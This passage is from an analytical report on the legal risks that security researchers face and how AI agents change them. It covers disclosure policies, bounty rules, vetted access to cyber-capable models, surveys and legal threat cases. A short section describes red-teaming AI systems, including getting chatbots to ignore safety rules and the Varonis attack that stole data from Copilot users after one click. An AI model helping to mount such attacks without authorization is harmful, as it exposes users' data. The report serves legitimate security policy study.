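| 4 | Explicit authorization, with exceptions to anti-hacking law, the DMCA and the company's own terms | 9 |
| 5 | Level 4 plus a published disclosure deadline | 0 |

The graders looked up each company's website in disclose.io's contact database, checked the main bounty platforms, and searched any policy they found for the promises that separate one level from the next. This method was error-prone. A version dated one day earlier had put only one company at level 4 and 46 at level 0. In the later version, Meta rose from level 2 to level 4 and the pension company TIAA from 0 to 4, because the graders searched more closely and found policies they had missed.

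Some errors survived the second pass. The entry for Nationwide, an American insurer, quotes the policy of a British building society with the same name. According to the notes, Lockheed Martin's policy deserves level 5, but its grade is 3. Phillips 66 is at level 0 because the graders couldn't read its policy, although they had confirmed that it runs a live program. IBM (2025) has published a safe harbor policy, yet its grade is "contact only". Travelers, FedEx and Albertsons were graded too high, at level 3, because of a promise that Synack, the security firm that handles their reports, made about its own conduct. Most of these mistakes understate protection, so the true number at level 4 or above is probably a little higher than nine.

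The figures for whether companies accept reports at all are more reliable, because a separate count produced similar results. For this week in security's *Dozens of America's largest companies have no simple way to report security*, a journalist checked the same 100 companies by hand. Of these, 65 had a disclosure policy or bug bounty, compared with 60 at level 2 or above in the grading, and 30 had no clear way to report a flaw, compared with 28 at level 0.

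A company that has a disclosure policy doesn't necessarily permit testing. UnitedHealth Group, the health insurer, invites reports but bans hacking, penetration testing and active scanning. HCA Healthcare, which runs hospitals, asks people not to test products in active use, for public safety, and promises no legal protection. Someone who happens to notice a flaw can report it to either company, but neither policy permits using an AI agent to search a patient portal for flaws. These are also some of the richest companies in the country, so the results are little guide to small hospitals or town councils, which may have no one to write a policy or read the reports.

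### Rules for agents and AI-written reports

Permission to test doesn't always cover automated testing. Pfizer promises not to take legal action over research that follows its policy, but the policy forbids automated scanning.

pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the developers of an AI testing tool, covers the 590 programs that a logged-in researcher could see on HackerOne. The developers searched each policy for words such as "scanner" and "automated" near words such as "prohibited". They concluded that 131 programs (22%) banned automation, 198 (34%) discouraged or limited it, 259 (44%) didn't mention it, and only two expressly allowed it. They also found that 171 programs (29%) had adopted the Gold Standard Safe Harbor.

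The developers have kept the underlying data private, and the keyword method is crude. It counts a limit on the rate of requests as discouragement, though a rate limit implies that some automation is acceptable. It also can't distinguish a ban aimed at noisy off-the-shelf scanners from one that the company would apply to a careful agent. HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* permits and encourages AI tools for finding flaws, provided the finder obeys each program's restrictions, so most silent programs are probably open to careful use of AI, although pwnkit's developers argue that silence is not consent. The audit supports the claim that about a fifth of programs forbid automation better than it supports the claim that almost none allow it.

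HackerOne's code rules out full autonomy by requiring a person to investigate and confirm each suspected flaw before submitting it. Having a second copy of the model check the first copy's reports, as Anthropic's researchers did in their tests, would not be enough. The person who runs the agent can collect the bounty and is responsible for what the agent does. Submitting low-quality or unverified reports in bulk brings a final warning, then a 12-month ban, then a permanent one.

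An agent also has to know what it may test. pwnkit's developers found that 23 of the 292 paying programs listed no usable targets in HackerOne's machine-readable data, because the companies had described their targets only in the policy text. An agent that relied on the data would skip those programs, and one that guessed the targets could test a system without authorization.

HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) set additional rules for companies that hunt for bounties. Companies must identify themselves as businesses, and account owners must verify their identity every year. Companies also may not put confidential information from the platform, including vulnerability details, into third-party AI tools without permission. This last rule seriously constrains a small firm that rents its model from an AI developer, because the model may need those details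 to check a report. It affects a firm that runs its own model much less.

Other new rules restrict who can submit reports. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, explains that HackerOne now requires identity checks before anyone can report to a paying program, while programs that don't pay remain open to everyone. Lee, who runs HackerOne's operations, attributes the change to an increase in reports, which were up 130% in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (Node.js, 2026) sets a minimum reputation score for people reporting flaws in Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs. Newcomers have no score, so they must contact the project's security team through a chat channel instead.

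Open-source projects were complaining about AI-written reports before such reports surged. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, required reporters to disclose any use of AI and said they would instantly ban anyone who submitted worthless AI-written reports (Willison, 2025). GitHub's *Raising the bar* is more permissive, leaving the choice of tools to researchers but holding them accountable for accuracy.

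These restrictions exist mainly because projects that cannot read all their reports have to filter them somehow, rather than because projects are hostile to outside finders. A reputation score is quick to check, but it favours people who already have a record. A newcomer reporting a real flaw found with a good AI tool may look the same as one reporting a fabricated flaw.

### Confidentiality terms

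A bounty program may also limit what a finder can publish. Kendra Albert, a lawyer who co-wrote the guide to research risks, argued in a 2025 talk that companies steer reports into bounty platforms and then require confidentiality agreements that can stop researchers from ever sharing their findings. Schneier supports the argument in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* and repeats a point from 2007 that private reporting works only while vendors fear publication.

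HackerOne requires finders to get a program's explicit approval before they publish any details, even if the program has rejected the report as a duplicate or as not applicable. A finder who publishes without approval gets a final warning the first time and a permanent ban the second. The default rules set no deadline after which a finder may publish without approval. Lee reports that AI agents now close nearly half of all reports, so software makes some of these rejections. A finder who disagrees can comment on the report, which sends it back to a person, but can't publish the details to show that the rejection was wrong.

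Stronger legal protection doesn't always come with more freedom to publish. Procter & Gamble is at level 4 in the Fortune 100 grading, but its policy requires the company's written permission to publish. McKesson, a drug distributor, forbids finders from telling anyone outside the company about a flaw.

A vendor's need for time to fix a flaw justifies delaying publication until a deadline, but not forbidding it permanently. Albert argues that courts would not enforce all of these restrictions. Finders can also avoid them by reporting outside the program. Submitting a report through HackerOne means accepting the company's policy, but a finder can instead write to the vendor directly or go through a coordinator such as CISA. They would lose the bounty, and also the company's safe harbor if it covers only people who use its program.

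### What AI developers allow

A finder who uses an AI agent has a contract with the model's developer as well as with the owner of the target. Developers publish usage policies, and a user who breaks one can lose their account or face legal action. Suppose a developer permits security testing only with the consent of the target's owner. If a hospital has no disclosure policy, the finder lacks its permission, so the developer's policy also bars them from using the model for the test. The developer's rule may be the stronger barrier, because the developer can make its model refuse the request, while the hospital may never notice the test.

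In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reserved their strongest cyber capabilities for users they had approved. *Policy Pulse*, disclose.io's newsletter, reported in September that OpenAI was limiting the advanced cyber abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to members of a vetting program called Daybreak Blue. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber only to what it calls trusted defenders, through its Fairwind Program. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 to its own trusted-access programs.

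The developers' reason is that attackers can use the same skills. A model that finds a flaw and writes a working exploit to prove it has done most of the work of an attack. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown flaws on its own and combined exploits to take full control of a hardened operating system. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" on its own risk scale. Anthropic had a further reason, which was that its own models had carried out intrusions that summer.

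Disclose.io objects that private vetting shuts out independent researchers, small organisations that run disclosure programs, and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Neither OpenAI nor Google had published its criteria by September, so outsiders couldn't check this claim or appeal a rejection. Google reported more than 650 partners. Some may be small, but the three that *Policy Pulse* names are large technology companies. Anthropic gave $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, to help with the load of reports. That money helps maintainers deal with flaws that others find, but it doesn't let them run the strongest models on their own code before an attacker does.

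Being excluded from the strongest models probably matters most for hard problems, such as finding flaws in operating systems and browsers. Weaker tools may be enough to find many flaws in websites. pwnkit's developers report that several autonomous testing agents, including their own, solve between 78% and 99% of a standard set of web security challenges, although real sites are messier. An independent finder studying an open-source operating system on a personal machine faces little legal risk but may not get access to the best model. An ordinary model might well find a flaw in a hospital portal, where the main obstacle is getting permission to look.

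Vetting also stops only those attackers who would have used that developer's model. That is a good reason to admit more defenders, but not to drop the checks, because an openly available model would help less skilled attackers too.

### When the AI system is the target

Using AI to test a portal is different from testing an AI system, such as a chatbot on the same portal. Someone testing a chatbot may try to make it ignore its safety rules or reveal information it shouldn't, without breaking into a computer in any ordinary sense, so it is unclear whether rules written for security research apply. In *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026), Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says the Justice Department's policy against charging good-faith researchers "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

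HackerOne responded in January 2026 with the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorized, refrain from legal action, relax terms of service that would forbid the work, and support researchers whom third parties sue. The safe harbor covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards or provoke unintended outputs. Companies can adopt it, the separate Gold Standard Safe Harbor, or both. A finder who uses an AI agent to test an ordinary website needs the Gold Standard version, because the AI version covers only tests of AI systems.

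The large AI developers have offered outsiders less than this. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer comprehensively protected independent evaluation, and that their policies often discouraged it. According to Johnson, OpenAI chooses who belongs to its testing network and what work to commission from them. Anthropic's disclosure policy lets outsiders look for flaws in its systems, but they must notify the company before publishing and do no more than is needed to prove a flaw exists.

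HackerOne's AI safe harbor has the same limit as other private promises. It applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). For example, a hospital whose chatbot runs on an AI developer's model can authorize tests of the chatbot, but it can't stop the developer from closing the account or enforcing its own terms.

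## What researchers and vendors report about legal risk

For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (2026), Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and the UK about times when their work had exposed them to legal risk. Park, a computer scientist and lawyer at New York University, also co-wrote the guide to research risks with Albert. Thomas is a computer scientist at the University of Strathclyde. The researchers described 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. Park and Thomas also interviewed eight professionals, some of them lawyers, who between them had helped thousands of researchers. The interviews took 54 hours and ran from November 2024 to January 2026, according to *Above the Parapets* (2026), a summary on disclose.io's blog.

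The way Park and Thomas recruited interviewees limits what their study can show. In *Research on legal risk experiences*, Park asked for volunteers who had experienced legal risk, including those who had only had to think seriously about it. Researchers who had never thought about the law had no reason to reply, so the interviews can explain how legal risk affects people who notice it, but not how many people who find flaws do notice it. Park and Thomas describe their analysis as qualitative and do not claim to measure this.

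### Abandoned projects and stockpiled flaws

Participants described dropping projects, keeping findings to themselves and avoiding whole areas of research because of legal risk. One cancelled a conference presentation: "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that." Others carried on despite the risk. Most often they explained their work as a public service, and some felt a duty to report flaws they had found by accident.

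Dropping a project early can do more damage than reporting a flaw to the vendor and then canceling a talk about it. The canceled talk keeps other people from learning about the flaw, but the vendor can still repair it. When a researcher drops a project early, a flaw may be left for an attacker to discover, and nobody will know that the project would have found it.

Some participants had found flaws but told nobody, for fear of legal consequences. Park and Thomas call this "stockpiling". The vendor can't fix a flaw it hasn't heard about, and the researcher holds information that criminals and governments would pay for. Three participants said people had offered them life-changing sums for their stockpiles and their silence, and they could not always tell who was making the offer. One of them, who refused, admitted thinking hard about it because the money would have let the whole family move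 to a better neighbourhood.

The interviews don't support the claim in Disclose.io's summary that stockpiling happens "at scale". They show that it happens and that buyers sometimes find out about it, but a sample of 36 people who volunteered because of their legal troubles can't show how common it is. Disclose.io also has an interest in the result, both because it campaigns for safe harbors and because Park and Thomas recommend it to companies as a source of help.

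In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report that participants named contract law far more often than any other source of legal risk. The CFAA came second, followed by the DMCA, defamation, the Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Participants said that much essential research may break the terms of service of the system under study. Defamation becomes a risk when a vendor says that a published finding is false and has hurt its reputation. Fraud becomes a risk when researchers hide who they are, for example by registering on a hospital portal as an invented patient.

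That ranking may not hold for people who look for software flaws, because some participants study social media platforms by collecting posts or setting up test accounts, and that work nearly always involves a website's terms. The ranking also counts how often people mentioned each area of law, not how much harm it could do them. A breach of contract usually does far less harm than a CFAA conviction. Still, if contracts worry researchers this often, amending only the anti-hacking statutes would leave much of their worry in place.

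Legal threats can do harm even if no lawsuit follows. Pisaniello and colleagues report that threats were costly and disruptive even where the legal basis was doubtful. One participant lost weight after legal threats over graduate research. In the most extreme cases, more than one participant went to prison on convictions that courts later overturned.

The outcome of a legal threat often depended on whether the researcher could get a lawyer. One lawyer told Park and Thomas that vendors frequently gave up as soon as a lawyer appeared for the researcher, which suggests that many threats were weak. Researchers who hired their own lawyers were very positive about the experience. Views of university lawyers, whose client is the university, were more often negative than positive.

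### Asking vendors for permission

A finder can avoid much of this risk by getting permission first. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, tested how often companies give it. They recruited four security researchers: two established academics, an independent researcher in the United States and another in the European Union. Each emailed randomly assigned companies that made consumer electronics or software, asking to test one product, such as a printer or a smart home device, and possibly to get around its security. When a company ignored the email, the researchers sent a registered letter to its legal department, except for the American independent, who chose not to.

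Recruiting the four was difficult. Two other academics and another independent researcher agreed to take part and then withdrew, two of the three because they feared retaliation from companies they dealt with.

Of the 75 companies, 36 replied. Fifteen gave permission, five refused, and ten began conversations that trailed off. The team ended the other six exchanges, mostly because the company wanted a phone call and the team had decided to keep everything in writing. A real finder would have agreed to a call, so the experiment probably slightly understates companies' willingness to give permission.

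Gamero-Garrido and colleagues report that academics got permission from companies much more often than independent researchers did (13 of 33 compared with 2 of 20). These totals leave out six exchanges that the team ended and 16 companies that may never have received the request. Most of those 16 had heard only from the American independent, so leaving them out inflates the independents' success rate. Across all companies in the experiment, academics got permission from 13 of 38 and independents from 2 of 37. The registered letters explain little of the gap, because they produced only four replies.

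The experiment doesn't show whether companies were responding to the university or to the person. The two academics had more than 150 publications and 35,000 citations between them, and a graduate student might have had far worse results. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues suspect that companies fear looking bad if they threaten a university, and that academics can count on its lawyers. Park and Thomas's interviews cast doubt on the second point, since researchers who had worked in both settings generally felt better protected in industry than in academia. This uncertainty matters more as AI tools improve, because many of the people newly able to find flaws will have neither a university affiliation nor a reputation.

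Thirteen of the fifteen companies that gave permission attached conditions. Twelve wanted to be told of any findings before publication, four wanted editorial control over the report, and two required a confidentiality agreement. Several asked the researchers to test only their own accounts and devices, which is a reasonable way to protect customers.

Companies that refused gave little explanation. One mentioned restrictions in its own contracts, which fits the earlier point that a company can't waive rights belonging to its suppliers. Another objected to a "blanket request to waive the rights" it held under the DMCA. In one exchange that broke down, a company's lawyer would not recommend granting permission without knowing how much say the company would have over the published report.

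The experiment was a response to the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that told US copyright regulators in 2014 that almost all software companies already had processes for working with independent researchers. Few of the companies in the experiment could offer terms when a researcher asked. But a company that won't give up its right to sue may have no plans to use it. Its lawyer risks nothing by ignoring a stranger's email and might lose a useful claim by agreeing. Large companies have also become more willing to commit themselves since 2017. In disclose.io's grading of June 2026, 34 of the Fortune 100 at least promised not to take legal action.

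### What the surveys asked, and whom

Four surveys have asked larger groups about legal risk. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues ran one alongside their experiment. *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* reports another, which volunteers from companies, government and civil society ran in 2016 under the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency. The claim that 80% of British security professionals worry about breaking the law comes from *Time for reform* (2020), by the trade association techUK and the CyberUp Campaign, which seeks to reform the Computer Misuse Act. For *Under Pressure* (2026), Dissent Doe (a pseudonym) and Whittaker, both journalists, surveyed security researchers and other journalists about threats.

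| Survey | Who answered | How the organisers reached them | Main result on legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | 110 vulnerability researchers | Emails to 1,369 people from security mailing lists | 38% had avoided a target over legal concerns; 22% had received a legal threat |
| NTIA | 414 researchers, about half in the US | Press, social media, personal networks, industry associations | 60% gave fear of legal threats as a reason to hesitate before reporting |
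| CyberUp Campaign and techUK | 46 people in the UK security industry, 11 answering for organisations | The two groups' newsletters, mailing lists and social media, and a parliamentary group | 80% had worried about breaking the law |
| Doe and Whittaker | 90 researchers and 22 journalists | Their own websites and social media | 52% of researchers had received a legal threat |

The survey by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues has the best design. The invitation mentioned the "challenges faced by security vulnerability researchers" but not the law. The question about legal concerns appeared in random order among four others, which asked whether people had passed over a target because it was unpopular, would take too long, or needed data or computing power they lacked. Respondents were about one and a half times as likely to strongly agree that legal concerns had put them off a target as they were,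 on average, to strongly agree with the other four reasons. However, 40 of the 110 respondents strongly disagreed that legal concerns had ever put them off.

About half of the respondents had feared legal action, and about a quarter of all respondents had dropped or changed a project because of that fear. In their comments, one reported having "destroyed my notes" and another had kept quiet about a flaw for a decade, so stockpiling existed before Park and Thomas named it. Others released their findings anonymously.

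Only 8% of the people invited finished the survey, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to. There is also a less obvious bias in the other direction, because the invitations went to people active on vulnerability mailing lists, and anyone the law had already driven out of the field would have been less likely to receive one.

The NTIA survey asked which reasons for hesitation came to mind when people were deciding whether to report a flaw, and respondents could choose more than one. The answers show that 60% worried about legal action, but not that any of them acted on the worry. In the same survey, 92% usually reported flaws privately to the vendor or through a third party, 4% usually went straight to the public, and 4% usually told nobody. The report concludes that fear of legal action is not a barrier in itself, though it may push people away from their normal practice.

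Those figures suggest that fear delays reports more often than it prevents them. But the question was about usual behaviour, so someone who reported nine flaws and withheld a tenth would have counted among the 92%. It also didn't cover people who avoid a system altogether and so have nothing to report. Other complaints were nearly as common as legal ones. More than half of the researchers had found dealing with a vendor mostly frustrating, and more than a quarter had published a flaw after the vendor missed a deadline.

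The NTIA group also surveyed 285 vendors and operators. Those with more developed procedures mostly said they had a disclosure policy because their customers cared about security or because they saw it as part of their responsibility as a company, and 54% of them said it reduced other costs. Only about a third of all respondents considered whether their own suppliers had a process for handling flaws. A hospital that welcomes reports about its portal may therefore depend on a software company that has no process for handling them.

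The British 80% figure describes very few people. The question asked whether respondents had ever worried about breaking the law while researching vulnerabilities or investigating attackers. The report doesn't give the number who answered it, but 32 people answered another question about whether they understood the Act. If the number was similar, 80% means about 25 people. Respondents had heard about the survey from organisations that wanted the law changed. According to the report, the 11 organisations in the survey employed 25,120 people, more than half the sector's workforce. This makes the sample look larger than it is, because only 11 people answered for those organisations.

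The question also covers both investigating attackers and testing systems for flaws. Investigators sometimes connect to criminals' servers, where asking for permission isn't practical. Their worry is weak evidence about people who want to test a hospital portal, since they can ask the owner for permission.

CyberUp Campaign and techUK asked whether researching vulnerabilities in products whose makers had no disclosure policy breached the Act. Of those who answered, 28% thought it did, 38% thought it did not, and the rest were unsure. The answers were mixed partly because the question did not specify whether the product ran on the finder's own machine or the vendor's server, and the answer depends on this. But professionals might have been expected to draw that distinction, and the results suggest that some finders take legal risks they don't know about while others avoid work that is legal.

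In Doe and Whittaker's 2026 survey, 52% of researchers had received a legal threat, compared with 22% in 2017. This is poor evidence that threats have become more common, because the 2026 survey was advertised as a study of threats, and Doe and Whittaker acknowledge that people who had experienced them were more likely to respond. They also report that 69% of respondents had faced legal threats, either personally or through an employer. That seems to be a share of the 86 people who had received any kind of threat, since it would otherwise contradict their statement that about half of all respondents had faced legal threats.

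Of the respondents who had received legal threats, 63% did not retract or change their work, 73% consulted a lawyer, and only 8% reported a lawsuit. Some of those who retracted had no say in it, because their employer didn't want to risk a court case. Others gave in because they had no employer or lawyer to support them. Across the whole sample, 44% said that fear of threats had affected their work, but this includes fear of criminals, some of whom had threatened violence, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the law alone.

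### Threats on the public record

Disclose.io keeps an archive, *Research Threats*, of legal threats against people who tested or reported on security in good faith. On 6 July 2026 it listed 75 confirmed incidents going back to 2000. According to a post introducing it, *disclose.io/threats*, entries are public incidents with dates and named parties. Threats that recipients kept private don't appear.

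The archive must miss most threats. About 47 of the 90 researchers who answered Doe and Whittaker's survey had received at least one, more than half the number the archive lists worldwide over 26 years. One of the two authors received a legal threat letter in the first half of January 2026, and the archive has no entry for that month. The archive also overcounts in places. It lists one Missouri case twice and includes a dispute over a researcher's use of the chip designer Arm's name in website addresses, which had little to do with finding flaws.

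In October 2021 the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* told Missouri's education department that one of its websites was exposing teachers' personal information. The newspaper held its story until the department had had time to protect the data. Governor Mike Parson responded by announcing a criminal investigation at a press conference. Josh Renaud, the journalist behind the story, was accused on television of being a hacker because he had looked at the page's source code, which any web browser will display. State law makes it a misdemeanor to access a computer without authorization and examine information about another person. The county prosecutor dropped the matter after about four months, which Renaud described as one of the hardest periods of his nearly 20-year career.

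While working for a customer, a German programmer found that software from a company called Modern Solution, which linked retailers' stock systems to online marketplaces, contained a password to a database of customer data. Modern Solution denied that there was a flaw but took the service offline, and the programmer published a report in June 2021. In September the police searched the programmer's home and took a PC, five laptops, a phone and five storage devices. A court threw the case out in June 2023 because the company had not protected the password properly. In January 2024 the programmer was nevertheless fined 3,000 euros for unauthorized access and spying on data.

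The prosecutor spent much of the trial arguing that the programmer had decompiled the software, which means converting it back into something like source code. The programmer said a text editor was enough because the password was stored in plain text. An AI agent examining a compiled program would routinely find a password like this. The legal risk begins when the agent or its user tries the password on the vendor's database, as the programmer did.

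Four computer science students in Malta emailed FreeHour, the maker of a student timetable app, about flaws they had found. The students gave the company 90 days to fix the flaws and asked whether they might qualify for a bounty. Police strip-searched three of them, searched their homes and took their computers. FreeHour's chief executive later said the company had received legal advice to report the email as a possible threat because it mentioned payment, set a 90-day ultimatum and described changes to the app's front end. A deadline and a question about a bounty are ordinary parts of coordinated disclosure, but a company that has never received a report may not know that.

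It isn't always clear whether a company has made a threat. In May 2026 a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published several unpatched Windows flaws with working exploit code. Microsoft replied with a public statement that mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit and possible cooperation with the police against people who facilitate cybercrime. Many in the security community took this as a threat. Microsoft then said it did not intend to pursue anyone solely for legitimate research. The archive counts this as a confirmed incident, although a stricter list might leave it out because Microsoft disowned the threat and the researcher had not followed Microsoft's disclosure process.

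### Why a low number of prosecutions doesn't settle the matter

Few of these disputes end in criminal charges. *The Cyber*, a paper that the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) published soon after the 2016 US election, calls federal prosecutions of security researchers for their research "extremely rare". Its authors knew of only one, the case against Auernheimer. This concession is significant because CDT is a civil liberties group that wants the CFAA narrowed, and more cases would have helped its argument.

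The count depends on who qualifies as a researcher. Disclose.io's archive has a separate list of people who "crossed the line", which includes three other American defendants. Bret McDanel received 16 months in prison after revealing a flaw in a webmail service. Eric McCarty faced a computer crime charge after exposing a flaw in a university's database. Stefan Puffer, who had found an insecure wireless network at a Texas court, was acquitted by a jury in 15 minutes. Counting all three as good-faith researchers gives a larger number than CDT's, but still only a handful in two decades.

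The law could deter many people or few and still produce a small number of prosecutions. Suppose 1,000 people would like to test live systems without permission. If all of them go ahead and one in 1,000 faces charges, there is one case. If fear of the law stops 900 and one in 100 of the rest faces charges, there is also one case. Court records can't be used to tell these situations apart because they don't include how many people held back.

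Researchers also face harms other than criminal charges. Renaud faced months of investigation without a trial, and the German programmer waited nearly a year and a half to get the seized equipment back. CDT notes that nobody has good figures on the number of investigations, and the researchers it interviewed considered both criminal and civil liability when planning their work. A person might reasonably avoid a project that carried even a small risk of a long investigation or seized equipment, particularly if it was a hobby or paid little.

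Finders may overestimate the danger. Most threats in Doe and Whittaker's survey did not become lawsuits, most people who received them stood by their work, and lawyers told Park and Thomas that vendors often backed off quickly. If finders do overestimate it, cheap legal advice might persuade some of them to continue without any change in the law. It wouldn't help those who understand the risk correctly, such as someone who wants to test a hospital portal without permission.

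Researchers also hold back for reasons other than the law. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* describes CDT's later interviews, in which researchers explained the limits they set on their testing and disclosure. Some wanted to avoid legal trouble, but others worried about harming third parties or damaging the reputation of researchers in general. A researcher who avoids testing a hospital's live system for fear of disrupting care is exercising good judgement, and a legal reform that changed this behaviour would not necessarily be an improvement.

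### Flaws that nobody looked for

None of these studies was designed to measure how AI agents change a finder's legal risk. Most predate capable agents, and the projects that Park and Thomas's participants described go back more than 30 years. The older results may understate the problem for people who find flaws in bulk. Suppose one vendor in 100 responds to a report with a legal threat, and vendors act independently. A researcher who reports flaws to five vendors over a career has about a 5% chance of receiving at least one threat, while someone who reports agent-found flaws to 100 vendors has about a 63% chance.

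Stockpiles of unreported flaws could grow in the same way. A person who is afraid to report flaws and finds two a year keeps only a few secret, while a person with an AI agent might keep hundreds. Park and Thomas argue that governments, which sometimes keep flaws secret for their own use, should favour getting them fixed more strongly as the risk of an adversary finding them rises. The same reasoning applies to private stockpiles.

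The surveys measure worry, threats and changes of plan, but the public is harmed by the flaws that stay in software because someone decided not to look for them. The CyberUp Campaign tried to estimate something like this in a second survey, reported in *Bringing the UK's cyber laws into the 21st century* (2023). It had 79 participants, but far fewer answered some questions, and the finding that 60% of researchers considered the Act a barrier to their work came from 25 people. Respondents said that fear of breaching the Act had led them to halt more than a third of their vulnerability research, and the campaign concluded that the benefits would have been at least three times as great under a better law. The figures don't support this conclusion, because if a third of the work stopped, restoring it would add only about half to the two thirds that went ahead.

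The campaign's estimate of lost jobs is weaker still. Three of 17 respondents said their firms had lost 50 or more employees to competitors in countries with more permissive laws. The campaign applied that proportion to all 1,979 firms in the sector and estimated 16,850 lost jobs. If one respondent had answered differently, the total would have changed by about a third.

Even honest, well-informed respondents can't say how many flaws a cancelled project would have found. Researchers could get a better estimate by running the same AI agent on software that outsiders avoid testing and on similar software whose vendors invite testing, then counting the old flaws that remain in each. They would have to allow for differences in code quality, since vendors who invite testing may also write better software. They would also need permission from the vendors who discourage testing, or have to accept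 the legal risk of testing without it.

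## What AI has found, and what happened to the findings

Published AI discoveries allow a rougher version of that comparison. Since 2025, government agencies, AI developers and software companies have searched large amounts of code with AI systems, and it is usually clear whose code it was and who agreed to the search. If the law keeps outside finders away from closed products and live systems, most of the flaws found should be in software that anyone may examine or that its owner examined. Most are, although the law is only one possible reason.

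### A competition with known answers

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the two-year AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025 with systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs totalling 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%.

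Planting flaws let the organisers count misses, and there were nine that none of the seven systems found. Misses cannot be counted in ordinary software because nobody knows how many flaws it contains. People chose the planted flaws, though, and natural ones may be harder to spot. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 patches for real flaws.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison makes the AI systems look cheaper than they were, because a bounty usually pays for one distinct flaw, while DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any scoring success as a task, including triggering a flaw, patching it, or judging a bug report correctly. A single flaw could therefore count many times as different teams worked on it. The teams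 spent $359,000 on computing and AI models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws they found. One system working alone would have spent less than seven systems hunting for the same flaws, so its cost per flaw probably lies between $152 and $5,000. Neither figure includes the time engineers spent building the systems.

The competitors had no legal worries because they worked on code that the organisers supplied. Afterwards DARPA offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real software, and tracked how they dealt with the maintainers. The finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time the programme ended in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. By then, newer AI models were finding many more flaws.

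### Whose software the newer systems searched

Outsiders have had great success finding flaws in open-source code, which they can study without permission. AISLE, a security company, used its AI system on OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet relies on. OpenSSL's release of 27 January 2026 disclosed twelve flaws that its maintainers hadn't known about. AISLE says its system found all twelve, in an account quoted in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026).

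Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports about Firefox over two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs as a result, but only 22 of them were security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Anthropic has since scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 of them, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

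Software makers have also searched their own code. After receiving Anthropic's reports, Mozilla built its own system, which it describes in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Its earlier experiments with AI had raised too many false alarms. The new system writes and runs a test for each suspected flaw and discards those it can't reproduce. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found the OpenBSD flaw, to find 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. It rated 180 of them high severity, though it bases that rating on the type of crash and doesn't check whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders had reported 41 of the 423.

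Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two successive versions of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 versions combined, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). Google's own AI tools found many of these bugs, and AI models now draft a fix for most vulnerabilities. By March 2026, outsiders had submitted more Chrome bug reports that year than in all of 2025. Chrome is mostly open source and has a bounty program, so outsiders who test it face little legal risk.

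Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could search their own software for flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks. One of them, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. OpenAI started a similar program for trusted partners in May 2026.

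The Apache Software Foundation joined Glasswing and scanned 230 of its own code repositories over three days in August. Its security team first invited projects to write down what their software is meant to protect against and which risks they had chosen to accept. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) reports that scans using these documents cost about a fifth less, because the AI did less work rediscovering deliberate design choices. An outsider scanning a closed product would rarely have such a document.

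AI can also find flaws in closed code when the owner allows a search. *Policy Pulse* reports that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, used AI agents to find more than 100 critical flaws in two days while working for one client. Mandiant's consultants confirmed the findings by reproducing the attacks.

A case from August 2026 comes closer to the disputed kind of research. Researchers at Varonis, a security company, repeatedly questioned Microsoft's Copilot assistant about its own design and discovered an undocumented feature. They used the feature to build an attack that could steal a user's data after one click. Microsoft repaired its servers and assigned a CVE identifier. The researchers were outsiders working on a closed, live product, although the AI system that helped them was also the one they were testing.

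| Who searched | What they searched | Why they could | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finalists in the DARPA challenge | Open-source programs with planted flaws | Organisers supplied the code | 54 of 63 found, 43 patched |
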